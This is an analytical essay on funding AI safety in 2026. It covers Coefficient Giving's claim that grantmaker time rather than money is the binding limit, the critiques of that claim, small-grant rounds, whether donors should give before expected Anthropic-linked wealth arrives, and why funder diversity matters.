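AI safety is short of both. Large donors mostly lack people to find, check and run good projects. Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion this year and says the main limit on its growth is its own staff time, not money. Small projects, and groups that don't want to depend on Coefficient, often still lack money. In July, the reviewers of a public round for small projects endorsed at least 58 that got nothing, because the round had only $1 million to give.

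### The argument for more grantmakers

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, argued that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, through donations and investments. He said most of that money was held up because very few advisers could find projects, check them and recruit founders for new ones. He expected a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to direct over $30 million in their first year, and plausibly over $100 million.

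The argument depends on what happens if Coefficient doesn't hire that person. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer people than it planned to hire, so when a strong candidate turns down an offer, often nobody does the work, whereas in most jobs the next-best candidate would do it slightly less well. In a passage quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, he predicted that the millions the candidate would have granted would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

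Staff numbers make the $30 million plausible. Manifund counts 43 grantmaking staff on Coefficient's AI-focused teams, or $23 million per person if Coefficient reaches $1 billion. The thirteen funders in Manifund's table have about 140 full-time AI safety staff, including support staff, or roughly $13 million per person.

In an article on grantmaking, 80,000 Hours expects the field to need dozens of new grantmakers even if yearly giving only doubles from its 2026 level. This is not independent support, because Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the article's author. The article describes one case in which Coefficient paid for two researchers to leave a major AI lab and start an organisation. Both had other offers, and Catherine Brewer, who works on Coefficient's AI grants, thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them.

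Most delayed money can still be granted later, though. Suppose a dollar granted next year does 80% as much good as a dollar granted now. A grantmaker who gets $30 million granted one year sooner then adds as much value as $6 million of extra grants. If rapid progress in AI means that next year's dollar does only half as much good, the figure rises to $15 million. Both amounts are very large for one person's yearly work, but well below the full $30 million.

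### Scott Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that he didn't understand how the money could be stuck. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well by Coefficient's own standards, for a total of $50 million. Palisade, Apollo Research and METR study or test dangerous behaviour in AI models, MATS trains researchers, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI.

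Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which hires part-time evaluators, sometimes including him. They look into applicants for a month or two and then recommend millions of dollars in grants. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it does more harm than good. He couldn't see how SFF could be useful while Coefficient begged for grantmakers and the five organisations still needed money.

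SFF's records partly support him. After twelve recommenders had advised on its 2025 round, SFF (2025) published recommendations beyond the roughly $35 million that Jaan Tallinn was providing, hoping other donors would fund them. Evaluators had already looked at this work, but it still lacked money.

Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups, but he gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient rates highly can still have a funding gap:

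- It wants a wider mix of donors, and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer.
- It could do useful things with more money, but not useful enough to pass Coefficient's bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
- It is in the queue for a renewal or a larger grant, and nobody has time to investigate it soon.

More grantmakers would help with the queue and with groups whose plans have changed, but would do little for groups that want other donors or for work below the funding bar. Muehlhauser didn't say how much of the gap each reason explains, so outsiders can't tell how much more Coefficient would give if it hired another grantmaker. One commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which reason applied to each applicant. This would take little effort, and SFF could then give more to groups that Coefficient liked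 but hadn't had time to investigate.

Muehlhauser also had private information that made him pessimistic about some SFF grantees, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have chosen them. His main answer to Alexander, however, was that Coefficient wanted many of its new staff for different work. As far as he knew, most SFF grants respond to applications, while his team would probably spend most of its new staff time deciding what the field lacks, designing an organisation to supply it and persuading somebody to run it.

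*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a guide for new grantmakers, gives a numerical reason to prefer creating excellent projects to picking out good proposals. Suppose a grantmaker creates a $1 million project that does ten times as much good per dollar as the funding bar requires. If the money would otherwise have gone to a project at the bar, she adds $9 million of value. If she instead spots a $1 million proposal worth 1.5 times the bar and gets it funded, she adds only $500,000. Creating the excellent project is therefore 18 times as valuable. According to the guide, many of its points come from reasoning rather than experience, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which project will be ten times better.

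Alexander was right that Coefficient could move more money without hiring anyone. It had already funded almost all of his five examples, most of them within the past year, and could have increased those grants after a short check. Muehlhauser's reply supports the narrower claim that *excellent new* projects need a lot of skilled staff time. Their exchange doesn't show how many such projects there are to find.

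The supply of excellent projects may once have been small. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, accepted that a lack of staff had limited its grants over the previous year or two. But when his team tried to work out what it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for money. He wrote this no later than March 2025, before Coefficient's technical grants more than tripled. Either more good projects have appeared since then, or Coefficient has become less selective.

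### How a small staff can spend $1 billion

The simplest response is to make bigger grants. Four recent grants total more than $308 million, almost a third of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

| Recipient | Grant ($ million) | Period | Average per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, for alignment research | 160 | Not published | – |
| Redwood Research, for technical safety research | over 70 | 2 years | over 35 |
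| Epoch AI, for data on AI progress | 68 | 3 years | about 23 |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute, for mathematicians | 10 | Initial grant | – |

Coefficient Giving has also simplified its grant approvals. It says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Staff have shortened their investigations and removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar. Coefficient approved the money for Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, 12 days after the first conversation.

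Faster decisions bring more mistakes, but they can still be worthwhile. Suppose a grantmaker has time for 10 slow investigations a year or 20 fast ones, and 7 in every 10 proposals are good. The slow method approves all 7 good projects and 1 of the 3 bad ones. The fast method approves all 14 good projects and 4 of the 6 bad ones. If each good project does 3 units of good, the fast method adds 21 units and lets through 3 more bad projects. It is the better method unless each bad project does more than 7 units of harm, over twice the good that a good project does. (This ignores the money spent on bad projects, which matters less when a funder has more money than staff time.)

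A failed campaign is more likely to do serious damage than a failed research project. 80,000 Hours spoke to grantmakers who regretted funding advocacy that led to a political backlash, and funding poor research that discredited a promising approach. Short investigations therefore suit laboratory work better than politics. Large early grants can also look worse with time. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post called Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight", although it is unclear whether a longer investigation would have changed the decision.

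Large grants also shift part of the work of finding people from the funder to the recipient. If Redwood spent $500,000 a year on each employee, including computing, $35 million would pay for 70 people for a year. Organisations can also use more money without hiring. For example, Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for more computing, which lets the same researchers run larger experiments.

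### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched a public search for founders of new AI safety organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* describes top talent as "the bottleneck to progress". Coefficient is also using talent scouts, offering a reward for referring successful founders and holding pitch days with other organisations.

In December 2025 *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* called for founders to fill several gaps that ordinary applications had left, including tools for spotting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use, software to stop thieves from copying models, and technology for checking whether countries are obeying an AI treaty. Coefficient had filled some earlier gaps by choosing a project and then headhunting a founder, but this takes far more staff time than judging an application. With an open call, some founders will come forward on their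 own.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of funding:

| Stage | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9–18 months to develop an idea and build a team |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18–36 months to launch and expand an organisation |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | A new organisation with an exceptional team, or growth at a proven one |

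Promising candidates send a proposal, then meet briefly with staff. Coefficient aims to decide quickly and pay soon afterwards. Founders whose early work goes well can ask for more money before the first grant runs out, even as early as three months in.

This process could favour people who pitch well over people with stronger plans, because meetings are short and a new organisation has no track record to check. Warning signs may also come late because, as Coefficient Giving points out, nonprofits have no growing revenue to show whether a plan is working. Pre-seed grants limit the damage by testing an idea with a relatively small sum, but a team that starts with scale funding skips that test.

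Coefficient doesn't expect to answer every submission. It automatically removes those that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI and those its software identifies as AI-written. The filter saves staff time, but it may reject a few good founders who used AI to polish their English. Coefficient also advises some people to join an existing group instead of starting a new one, which may need expertise or contacts that another group already has.

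### Small grants are short of different things

A large funder has a good reason to ignore small projects. A grantmaker who awards $30 million over a working year of 1,800 hours awards almost $17,000 an hour. At that rate, she can justify spending less than two hours on a $30,000 grant, which is hardly enough to read the application and talk to the applicant. Yet $30,000 could pay a researcher for several months.

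Manifund tried to serve these people with its *grantmaking.ai* round, which offered $5,000 to $50,000 for projects that reduce existential risks from AI and accepted individuals without a legal entity. Anton Makiievskyi supplied the money. The three named reviewers were Gavin Leech, who co-founded a research group, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster. The priority deadline was 13 July, and the reviewers were due to decide by 28 July.

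| Stage of the round | Number of applications |
|---|---|
| Received | 581 |
| Left after initial screening | 438 |
| Endorsed by reviewers | 91 |
| Funded | 33 |

The 33 grants averaged $30,303. Funding another 58 endorsed projects at that average would have cost about $1.76 million. At this year's rate, all AI safety donors together commit that much in roughly ten hours. Some endorsed projects may not have deserved a grant, since reviewers had only a few weeks to assess hundreds of applications, and some applicants may have found money elsewhere. But the missing sum is too small to be explained by a lack of money in the field as a whole, and the round instead needed another donor willing to rely on its reviewers.

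Alexander has faced both shortages in his grants programme, which covers many causes besides AI safety. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants. He told unsuccessful applicants that the programme had turned down some great ideas because it didn't have enough money, and others because it couldn't evaluate them deeply enough.

BlueDot Impact limits the work of evaluation by making quick decisions about small sums. It decides on rapid grants of up to $20,000 in an average of five days and on career grants in an average of 12. Seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for new projects take about four weeks. These times don't measure how much the grants achieve. BlueDot also introduces its seed grantees to larger funders such as Coefficient and Longview, which gives those funders some evidence about a founder before they risk millions.

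*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* gives a similar rule for small opportunities, which is to fund any project that is within the grantmaker's field, seems great and is unlikely to do much worse than waste the money. But a funder known to follow this rule would attract people who want easy money, and the author asks readers not to send requests.

Having more funders also raises the risk that a weak project gets funded, because it has more chances of approval. 80,000 Hours warns of adverse selection, meaning that a proposal may still be looking for money because other funders have spotted its faults. If five funders judge a bad proposal independently, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. Funders can reduce this risk by sharing their reasons for rejecting a project, but they then become more likely to repeat one another's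 mistakes.

SFF's 2026 round shows how a part-time panel can struggle when it has more money to allocate. SFF had planned for six recommenders to advise on $10–20 million in its main track. Across all three tracks, the twelve recommenders advised on about $63 million, over $5 million each. Applications closed on 22 April, and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. The process also drew a backlash from some evaluators.

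During the round, SFF's organisers asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. According to Manifund, the organisers later corrected messages that had wrongly suggested these organisations could approve or veto a grant. The dispute was about who decides and which projects might do harm, so hiring more evaluators might not have settled it.

SFF also lets about 40 people approve grants without waiting for the main round, each from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to around $20 million. This is much like regranting, and it works best for projects that one well-informed person can judge.

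### Researchers, managers and founders

Coefficient Giving claims there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", yet training programmes reject most of their applicants. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says one such programme, MATS, takes around 100 people at a time and accepts 4–7% of applicants, which implies about 1,400 to 2,500 applications for a full group. Over 80% of MATS alumni reportedly work full-time in AI safety and security.

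Many people want to enter the field, but they aren't necessarily ready to lead a research project. Alexander has complained about organisations that say they desperately need people and then reject thousands of clever applicants, which is partly why he stopped urging his friends to apply for such jobs. The shortage is mostly of people with particular skills, and advertisements that don't name those skills waste both applicants' and employers' time.

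Grantmaking has the same problem. Another Coefficient grantmaker had suggested in an earlier comment that candidates needed about six years of relevant experience. Muehlhauser disagreed, naming four colleagues who had joined his team early in their careers and directed large sums in grants within 18 months. He added that Coefficient can hire only so many junior people before it needs more experienced managers. Another commenter pointed out that the four had all studied at Harvard or Oxford, so their success doesn't show that the job is open to most graduates.

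Managers are likely to become scarcer as organisations grow quickly. BlueDot's chief executive reported in October that its staff had grown from 6 to 20 in six months and would reach around 50 over the next year. If each manager can supervise six people, 30 new employees need five more managers, who also have to learn how BlueDot works. Coefficient may have reached a similar limit. In September it was "hiring aggressively", but by 15 October it had just finished a hiring round for its AI teams and its careers page listed no vacancies. New grantmakers need training before they can award much money.

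There is little good evidence on founders, but the available figures suggest that those who get started can raise money. Halcyon Futures, which starts and funds organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, reports that it has launched 30 organisations, which have since raised $500 million. That averages almost $17 million each, though the total includes companies, and a few large deals may account for most of it. BlueDot has put 50 people through a five-day programme for founders, and they have raised more than $10 million in outside funding. Both organisations choose people who already look promising, so an average applicant would probably raise less.

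Coefficient thinks many staff at leading AI companies would do more good by starting their own projects. The value of a new founder is the difference between the new work and the work that everyone involved would otherwise have done. An engineer who leaves a job improving a chatbot gives up no safety work, but one who leaves a safety team does, and her new organisation may also recruit researchers from other nonprofits.

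### What each shortage does to the value of a dollar

The table below compares three situations, each with a shortage of only one thing. It measures value in dollars of grants made now at the funding bar, and assumes that a dollar granted next year does 80% as much good as one granted now. The grantmaker handles $30 million a year, and her judgement makes those grants 10% better. The founder runs a $1 million project that does ten times as much good per dollar as a grant at the bar, after subtracting the value of the work she and her staff gave up.

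| What is short | Another $1 million | Another grantmaker | Another such founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $1 million | $3 million, from better choices | About $9 million |
| Grantmakers' time | $0.8 million, because it waits a year | $6 million from earlier grants, plus any gain from better choices | About $9 million, once someone assesses her project |
| Founders | $0.8 million, because it waits for a project | About $9 million for each such founder she recruits | About $9 million |

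The inputs are invented, but the comparison shows why an excellent founder is valuable in every case. Her project is so far above the bar that it hardly matters whether the money would otherwise have gone to a weaker grant or sat idle. An average founder's $1 million project, at 1.5 times the bar, adds only about $0.5 million to $0.7 million.

A grantmaker's value depends on how she spends her time. She can help by assessing good applications if any are waiting. Once those run out, reading more applications achieves little, and she should look for founders or persuade existing groups to take on more. For example, Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy start a fellowship to teach practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and it went ahead because of his advice and a grant.

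A donor can avoid the grantmaker shortage by giving directly to a project she can judge herself. The project can then use her money without waiting for a grantmaker to investigate it. Her gift can do even more at a group that limits Coefficient's share of its budget, because Coefficient may then be able to give more too. But if she gives to a large funder that already has more money than its staff can grant, her money will have to wait until they can grant it.

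## Should a donor give before the new money arrives?

A small donor should probably give now if she knows a good project that could spend the money now. The decision depends less on how likely the new money is than on what would happen to existing funding if it never came. A donor who fears a crash has a reason to keep some money back.

Jeff Kaufman, who works at SecureBio, argued for giving sooner in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). He usually gives away half his income, but that December he was considering giving from his savings too. Many Anthropic employees shared his outlook and might soon have billions of dollars, so he expected his favourite projects to be limited by capacity rather than money.

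In Kaufman's example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. The second $100,000 would increase the charity's funding by 9% if given this year, but by only 1% if given next year. If returns are logarithmic, it would do almost nine times as much good this year. Kaufman wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it, and didn't want to make the same mistake again.

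He and his wife, Julia Wise, acted on the argument. They had given half their income since 2014, but in 2025 they gave 81%, according to Kaufman's *Donating 80% while it still counts*. That was less money than they gave in some earlier years, because he had left a big tech company for a nonprofit in 2022. Their net worth still rose by 18% after inflation because of the shares in their retirement accounts. He now thinks they should stop adding to those accounts so they can give more.

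Kaufman reasons that the couple's savings would improve their lives only if the world stays fairly normal, which he thinks is increasingly unlikely. He puts the chance of substantial change by 2028 at about 55%, mainly because of AI. If he is wrong, they should still be financially secure, because they could pay off their house and have about $1 million left, and they rent out parts of the house. One commenter with much smaller retirement savings found the post slightly worrying.

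### Three different reasons to hurry

Kaufman gives three reasons to donate early. Donors who wait may find worse opportunities, early grants may help build organisations that can use later money, and people may have only a short time to influence how AI turns out.

The best evidence that later money does less good comes from global health. GiveWell lowered its bar from 8x to 6x in 2026, so a dollar given at the old bar did a third more good than a dollar given at the new one. Waiting would have done more good only if the donor's savings had grown by more than 33% in the meantime.

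AI safety donors at least doubled their yearly commitments between 2025 and 2026, so Kaufman was right to expect more money, although most of the increase came from Coefficient Giving. But no published funding bar shows whether the next dollar does less good than before. Even *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which favours investing and giving later, does not model how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

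One reply to Kaufman was that large funders should already have moved money from years when it does little good to years when it does more. If they had done this perfectly, a small donor would do no more good by giving early. Coefficient has increased its giving partly because it expects new donors. But giving early probably still does more good for small projects that Coefficient's staff have no time to assess.

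The new money also won't reach every cause. Another commenter doubted that Anthropic's wealth would help groups that want to pause AI development. If so, these groups may be just as short of money in 2028. Donors to election campaigns also face little risk of being crowded out, because US law limits how much each person can give to a candidate, but they have to give before the election. Kaufman and Wise have recently favoured political donations, and Kaufman's list of their gifts includes $7,000 to a Colorado candidate in March 2026.

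The claim about building organisations has more direct support from people who run or fund them. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations "need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans", so money today is worth more than money in two years. Kaufman found the same when he ran a programme to detect pandemics. These accounts are based on experience rather than measurement, but a group of five would probably struggle to spend $20 million well within a few months. An early gift can help it hire a manager and learn from a first project before larger donors arrive.

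Kaufman gives most weight to the third claim, that the time to influence AI is short. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026), a forum post by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, gives several examples. Politicians are forming their positions on AI, and groups that want to advise them may need years to earn their trust. New researchers need time to learn the field. The author is confident that donors should give early, but less sure how much difference it makes.

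The evidence for a short window is mostly forecasts. In 2024 Kaufman gave a 10% chance that AI, war or another major event would make everything "weird" within two years. He later judged that the world had changed, but not in ways that strongly affected his family's spending. That outcome fits his forecast, but it is little evidence of whether 55% is right for 2028.

The second and third claims also conflict if the window is very short. An early gift that prepares an organisation for large grants in 2028 is no use if the important decisions about AI come in 2027. A donor who expects decisions that soon should fund work that produces results within months. A donor who thinks the window will stay open for ten years has more reason to fund training and build organisations.

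### Timaeus and the $143,000 grant

Timaeus began as a six-month project on developmental interpretability, the study of how AI models acquire their internal structure during training. Its first funding was $143,000 from four regrantors on Manifund in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $455,000 later that year, and Coefficient gave $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it would merge into Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160 million grant.

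Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early donors as if they had invested in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

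Even as an analogy, the calculation is too generous, because early investors in a startup usually own a smaller share after each new funding round. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of three later rounds, the return would be 27-fold and the stake would be worth $3.9 million, less than Manifund's regranting budget. The figure also measures money raised later, and a group can raise a great deal without making AI any safer.

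It is also unclear how much the first grant changed. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, told Manifund that the team could "start months earlier than we otherwise would have", which suggests that Timaeus would have existed anyway. The earlier start could still have been valuable, and might have helped Timaeus win its second grant.

Manifund also picked Timaeus as an example after it had succeeded. Manifund (2026) put it first in a list of its best early grants, published to raise money for more regranting. If a programme funded 50 projects at random and one in 25 went on to raise a lot of money, it would have about two impressive successes to report, even if its grants made no difference. A fair test would follow every project that regrantors funded in 2023, along with similar projects that they turned down. Manifund publishes all its regrants, so outsiders could at least follow the funded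 projects.

Still, the case shows that a small, quick grant can come before a very large one. Manifund thinks this happens too rarely because of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay. One commenter suggested that a large funder who later supports a project should repay the small funder who backed it first. The small funder could then grant the same money again, and would no longer have a reason to avoid projects that Coefficient might eventually fund.

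### A rule for deciding

A donor who wants to do the most good should give now if

value of a dollar today > value of a dollar next year × (1 + investment return)

For example, suppose a charity gets $1 million this year, returns are logarithmic and a donor's savings earn 7%. If a windfall raises its funding to $10 million next year and it has no new projects, an extra dollar will then do a tenth as much good as one given today. A dollar saved today will have grown to $1.07, so it will do 10.7% as much good, and the donor will lose 89% of her impact by waiting.

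If the windfall doesn't come and the charity's funding stays at $1 million, the saved dollar does 1.07 units of good. Waiting has gained her 7%. If *p* is the probability of the windfall, she breaks even when

0.107*p* + 1.07(1 − *p*) = 1

This gives a *p* of about 7%. She should give now if she thinks the windfall is more likely than that, because she could lose much more by waiting than by giving early.

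But the windfall might fail to arrive because AI shares have crashed, and existing donors could then cut back too. If the charity's funding halves, a dollar given next year does 2 units of good, and a dollar saved until then at the 7% return does 2.14. The break-even probability is then 56%.

| What the windfall does | Break-even if funding otherwise stays the same | Break-even if funding otherwise halves |
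|---|---|---|
| Funding rises tenfold | 7% | 56% |
| Funding rises 2.5-fold | 11% | 67% |
| Funding rises 2.5-fold and good projects double | 33% | 89% |

In the middle estimate for AI safety as a whole, Anthropic's donors add $2.4 billion a year to the present $1.55 billion, which is closer to the middle row than to Kaufman's example. The last row shows how much the case for giving early weakens if the supply of good projects grows too. A donor who thinks a crash is the main alternative to the windfall therefore needs to be fairly sure of the windfall before giving everything away.

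Holding money back as insurance against a crash also requires that the donor's savings keep their value in the crash. If she holds AI shares and they lose half their value when the charity's funding halves, she gains nothing by waiting. The money is better held in investments that don't depend on AI companies.

Even if no new money is coming, the risk of waiting too long can be reason enough to give now. If funding stays the same and savings earn 7%, giving now is better if there is more than about a 6.5% chance that next year will be too late.

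All of this assumes that a gift made now also gets spent soon, rather than sitting in a donor-advised fund.

### The case for waiting

Kaufman said his forecast could fail if Anthropic went bust, took a long time to list, or had staff who preferred other causes. The first two worries have eased. In December 2025 a prediction market's median date for the listing was June 2027, but Anthropic listed in November 2026, at five times the $300 billion valuation he had mentioned. It is still unclear how much of the money will go to AI safety.

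A forecast can also be right about the total and wrong about who will give. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, an earlier post, predicted that the most urgent gaps in AI safety would probably be better covered within a couple of years. It gave the Navigation Fund as an example of a new donor, but the fund's promised AI safety money never seems to have arrived. Other funders did expand, but a charity that had hired staff in expectation of the Navigation Fund's money would have been in trouble.

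Early growth can therefore harm a group. Suppose a group with a $1 million budget receives another $1 million and doubles its staff. If nobody renews the gift, the group must lay off half its staff the following year, as some of FTX's grantees may have had to. An early donor can limit this risk by paying for work that doesn't need renewed funding, such as a trial of a new idea or six months of a founder's time.

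Waiting may also help donors choose better. *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) presents this as part of Philip Trammell's case for investing. Future donors will know things that today's donors don't, and will have more money to act on them. In AI safety, though, much of that knowledge comes from trying projects and seeing which work, so donors would learn less if they all waited.

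*Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) also shows how a patient donor can gain when others spend quickly. It models two funders who support the same public good, one of whom cares more about the future. In the simplest cases, the impatient funder pays for everything until some date, and the patient one pays for everything afterwards. The impatient funder can spend even faster because the patient one will cover the later years. For a very patient funder with a small share of the money, a legal minimum on yearly payouts would be almost as bad as losing the whole budget.

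This is Kaufman's example in reverse. If other donors give $10 million this year and $1 million next year, an extra $100,000 adds about 1% now but almost 10% next year. By both arguments, a donor should give when others are giving little. In AI safety, that would mean waiting if Anthropic's staff spent most of their money by the early 2030s and left a shortage behind. But waiting would help only if the shortage came while money could still make a difference, and Trammell's model doesn't include a date after which it can't.

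MacAskill and Tom Davidson, his colleague at the research organisation Forethought, make a different case for waiting. They expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does much of the work of improving AI. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that donors should spend most of their money during this period. By then, investments could have grown 10- to 100-fold, and AI could do the work that nonprofits now struggle to hire people for. They think the case is much weaker for small donors, presumably because today's best projects can use all the money a small donor has to give.

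A draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give about 5% of their money before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), a reply from Manifund, argues for 30–50%, mainly because future donors already own AI shares. If a donor's $1 billion grows tenfold, their money will too. In Manifund's example, she might provide half of all funding this year, but only 1% later, when funding has reached a trillion dollars a year.

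The $1 trillion figure is based on other donors already having $100 billion a year to give, which is about the top of Ransohoff's range for all causes. AI safety would get only part of that. An extra $1 billion this year would make up 39% of AI safety funding. If that $1 billion and the $2.4 billion a year from Anthropic's donors both grew tenfold, the donor's share would still be 28%. That is a much smaller fall than Manifund suggests, so Manifund's argument weakens the case for waiting but doesn't refute it.

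The two sides also disagree about what the money is for. According to one commenter, MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so he wants to steer towards the best of them as well as prevent extinction. Later donations might have more influence on which future we get. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the best opportunities will be gone by then, because either humanity will already have lost or safety work will have plenty of funding.

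Cook is also unsure. His model with Corlouer allows for spending after a "fire alarm" that warns of imminent AGI, when safety research can return more per dollar than before. But Trammell found a subtle problem in how the model handles this, and Cook hasn't rerun it. Cook guesses that money probably won't be useful by the time of the alarm, so donors should give more aggressively now.

### Preparing without a guarantee

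Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient, followed Kaufman's post with advice for people who expect more money. According to Transformer, he urged organisations to prepare for more media attention and invest in "high-integrity conduct". This includes better rules on conflicts of interest and more careful checks on new staff. These precautions cost little and are useful even if the money never comes.

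Anschell's career advice is riskier. He thinks it is a great time to found organisations or test projects that could later use large sums, and he expects earning to give to become less valuable. Todd gave similar advice in 2021, shortly before FTX collapsed. The money behind Anthropic's promises is more secure than FTX's was, but a person who quits a well-paid job still needs a plan in case they don't get a grant. Kaufman left a tech company for SecureBio and thinks the move was worthwhile, even though it left him with much less to give.

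Charities can prepare for new money in ways they won't regret if it doesn't come. GiveDirectly's investment in a larger supply of mobile phones, for example, removes an obstacle to growth without committing it to a much larger payroll. Its chief executive, Nick Allardice, told the Associated Press that he feels "cautious optimism" but can't foresee what will happen. An AI safety group could similarly train a second manager or write a plan for twice its present budget, and leave most of the hiring until the money arrives.

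## Does it matter who the money comes from?

The source of the money matters a lot to policy groups and to organisations that check AI companies' work. For them, a dollar from a new, independent donor can be worth more than another dollar from Coefficient Giving. The source matters much less to an alignment researcher who only needs a salary.

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving offered several reasons for its claim that outside donors' grants can be two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. One is that Good Ventures turns down some work that Coefficient's staff rate highly. For example, some conservative groups could do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. If Good Ventures would never fund a project, a new donor's gift to it doesn't displace Good Ventures' money.

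A donor's identity can also affect how effective a policy group is. Coefficient thinks right-of-centre groups benefit from funders who are recognisably right-of-centre, and groups working on European policy from recognisably European ones. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* reports that probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States didn't want to seem under an American organisation's influence. A German think tank could hire the same people with $1 million from California or from Berlin, but a German legislator might be quicker to dismiss its advice if the money came from California.

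Coefficient also admits that it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI models had made technical safety research more valuable. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of this research, and Coefficient spent 2025 catching up. When one funder supplies more than half of a field's money, a mistake like this can hold back a whole line of research.

Coefficient's remaining argument was that AI safety had too little money overall, and it estimated that climate philanthropy was about 20 times as large. But this supports more money from any donor, including Good Ventures, and the argument is weaker now that Coefficient's own AI giving is on course to nearly triple. Coefficient was also recruiting clients for its advisory service, and it gave no calculation for the "two to five times" claim.

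### What a second funder changes

Suppose one funder provides 80% of a policy group's $5 million budget. If that funder leaves, the group has $1 million left. If the funder had provided only 40%, the group would still have $3 million and could probably keep its best people. At 40%, the group's director would also find it easier to publish something the funder dislikes.

If a group limits its main funder to a share *s* of its budget, each dollar from other donors lets that funder add *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars. This is $1 at a limit of 50%, 67 cents at 40% and 33 cents at 25%. A stricter limit makes the group more independent, but a new donor's dollar then brings in less from the main funder. It brings in nothing if the main funder didn't want to give more anyway.

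A second funder can also rescue a good project that the first one wrongly rejected. Suppose each funder rejects 30% of good projects. If they decide independently, both will reject the same good project only 9% of the time. If they always agree, the second funder rescues nobody. More generally,

probability that both refuse = q² + r × q(1 − q)

Here *q* is each funder's chance of refusing a good project, and *r* is the correlation between their decisions, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If *q* is 30% and *r* is 0.5, both refuse 19.5% of good projects. Of the good projects the first funder refuses, the second then funds only half as many as an independent funder would.

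Several funders in AI safety share advice. Coefficient was advising more than 20 individual donors in October 2025, and it also introduces donors to Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says Coefficient helps move money from "dozens of other AI safety funders". According to Manifund, JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, is on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked FAR.AI, one of its own grantees, for opinions on other groups' disputed applications.

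These people may be excellent judges, and sharing information helps funders avoid weak projects. But an applicant who fails to convince one of them may meet the same person, or the same opinion, at the next funder. A new donor who follows Coefficient's advice adds money without adding a second opinion. Moskovitz, an existing donor, does add a second opinion when he gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses evaluators outside Coefficient.

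| Whose money | Who judges the project | A second opinion? | Less reliance on one fortune? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Coefficient | No | No |
| Moskovitz | Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders | Yes | No |
| A new donor | Coefficient, as adviser | No | Yes |
| A new donor | The donor or a separate adviser | Yes | Yes |

Even separate advisers may think alike, because many of the field's funders and researchers come from effective altruism, as do many of the likely new donors. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Thousands of new donors could make the same mistake if they all trust the same few experts.

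### When the donors own shares in an AI company

Donations from Anthropic's shareholders would reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna, but these donors' wealth depends on a company that some of their grantees assess. The sums are large enough for this to matter, since the founders, staff and company have promised shares worth about $250 billion to charities of all kinds.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its models. The new version recommends that major AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers.

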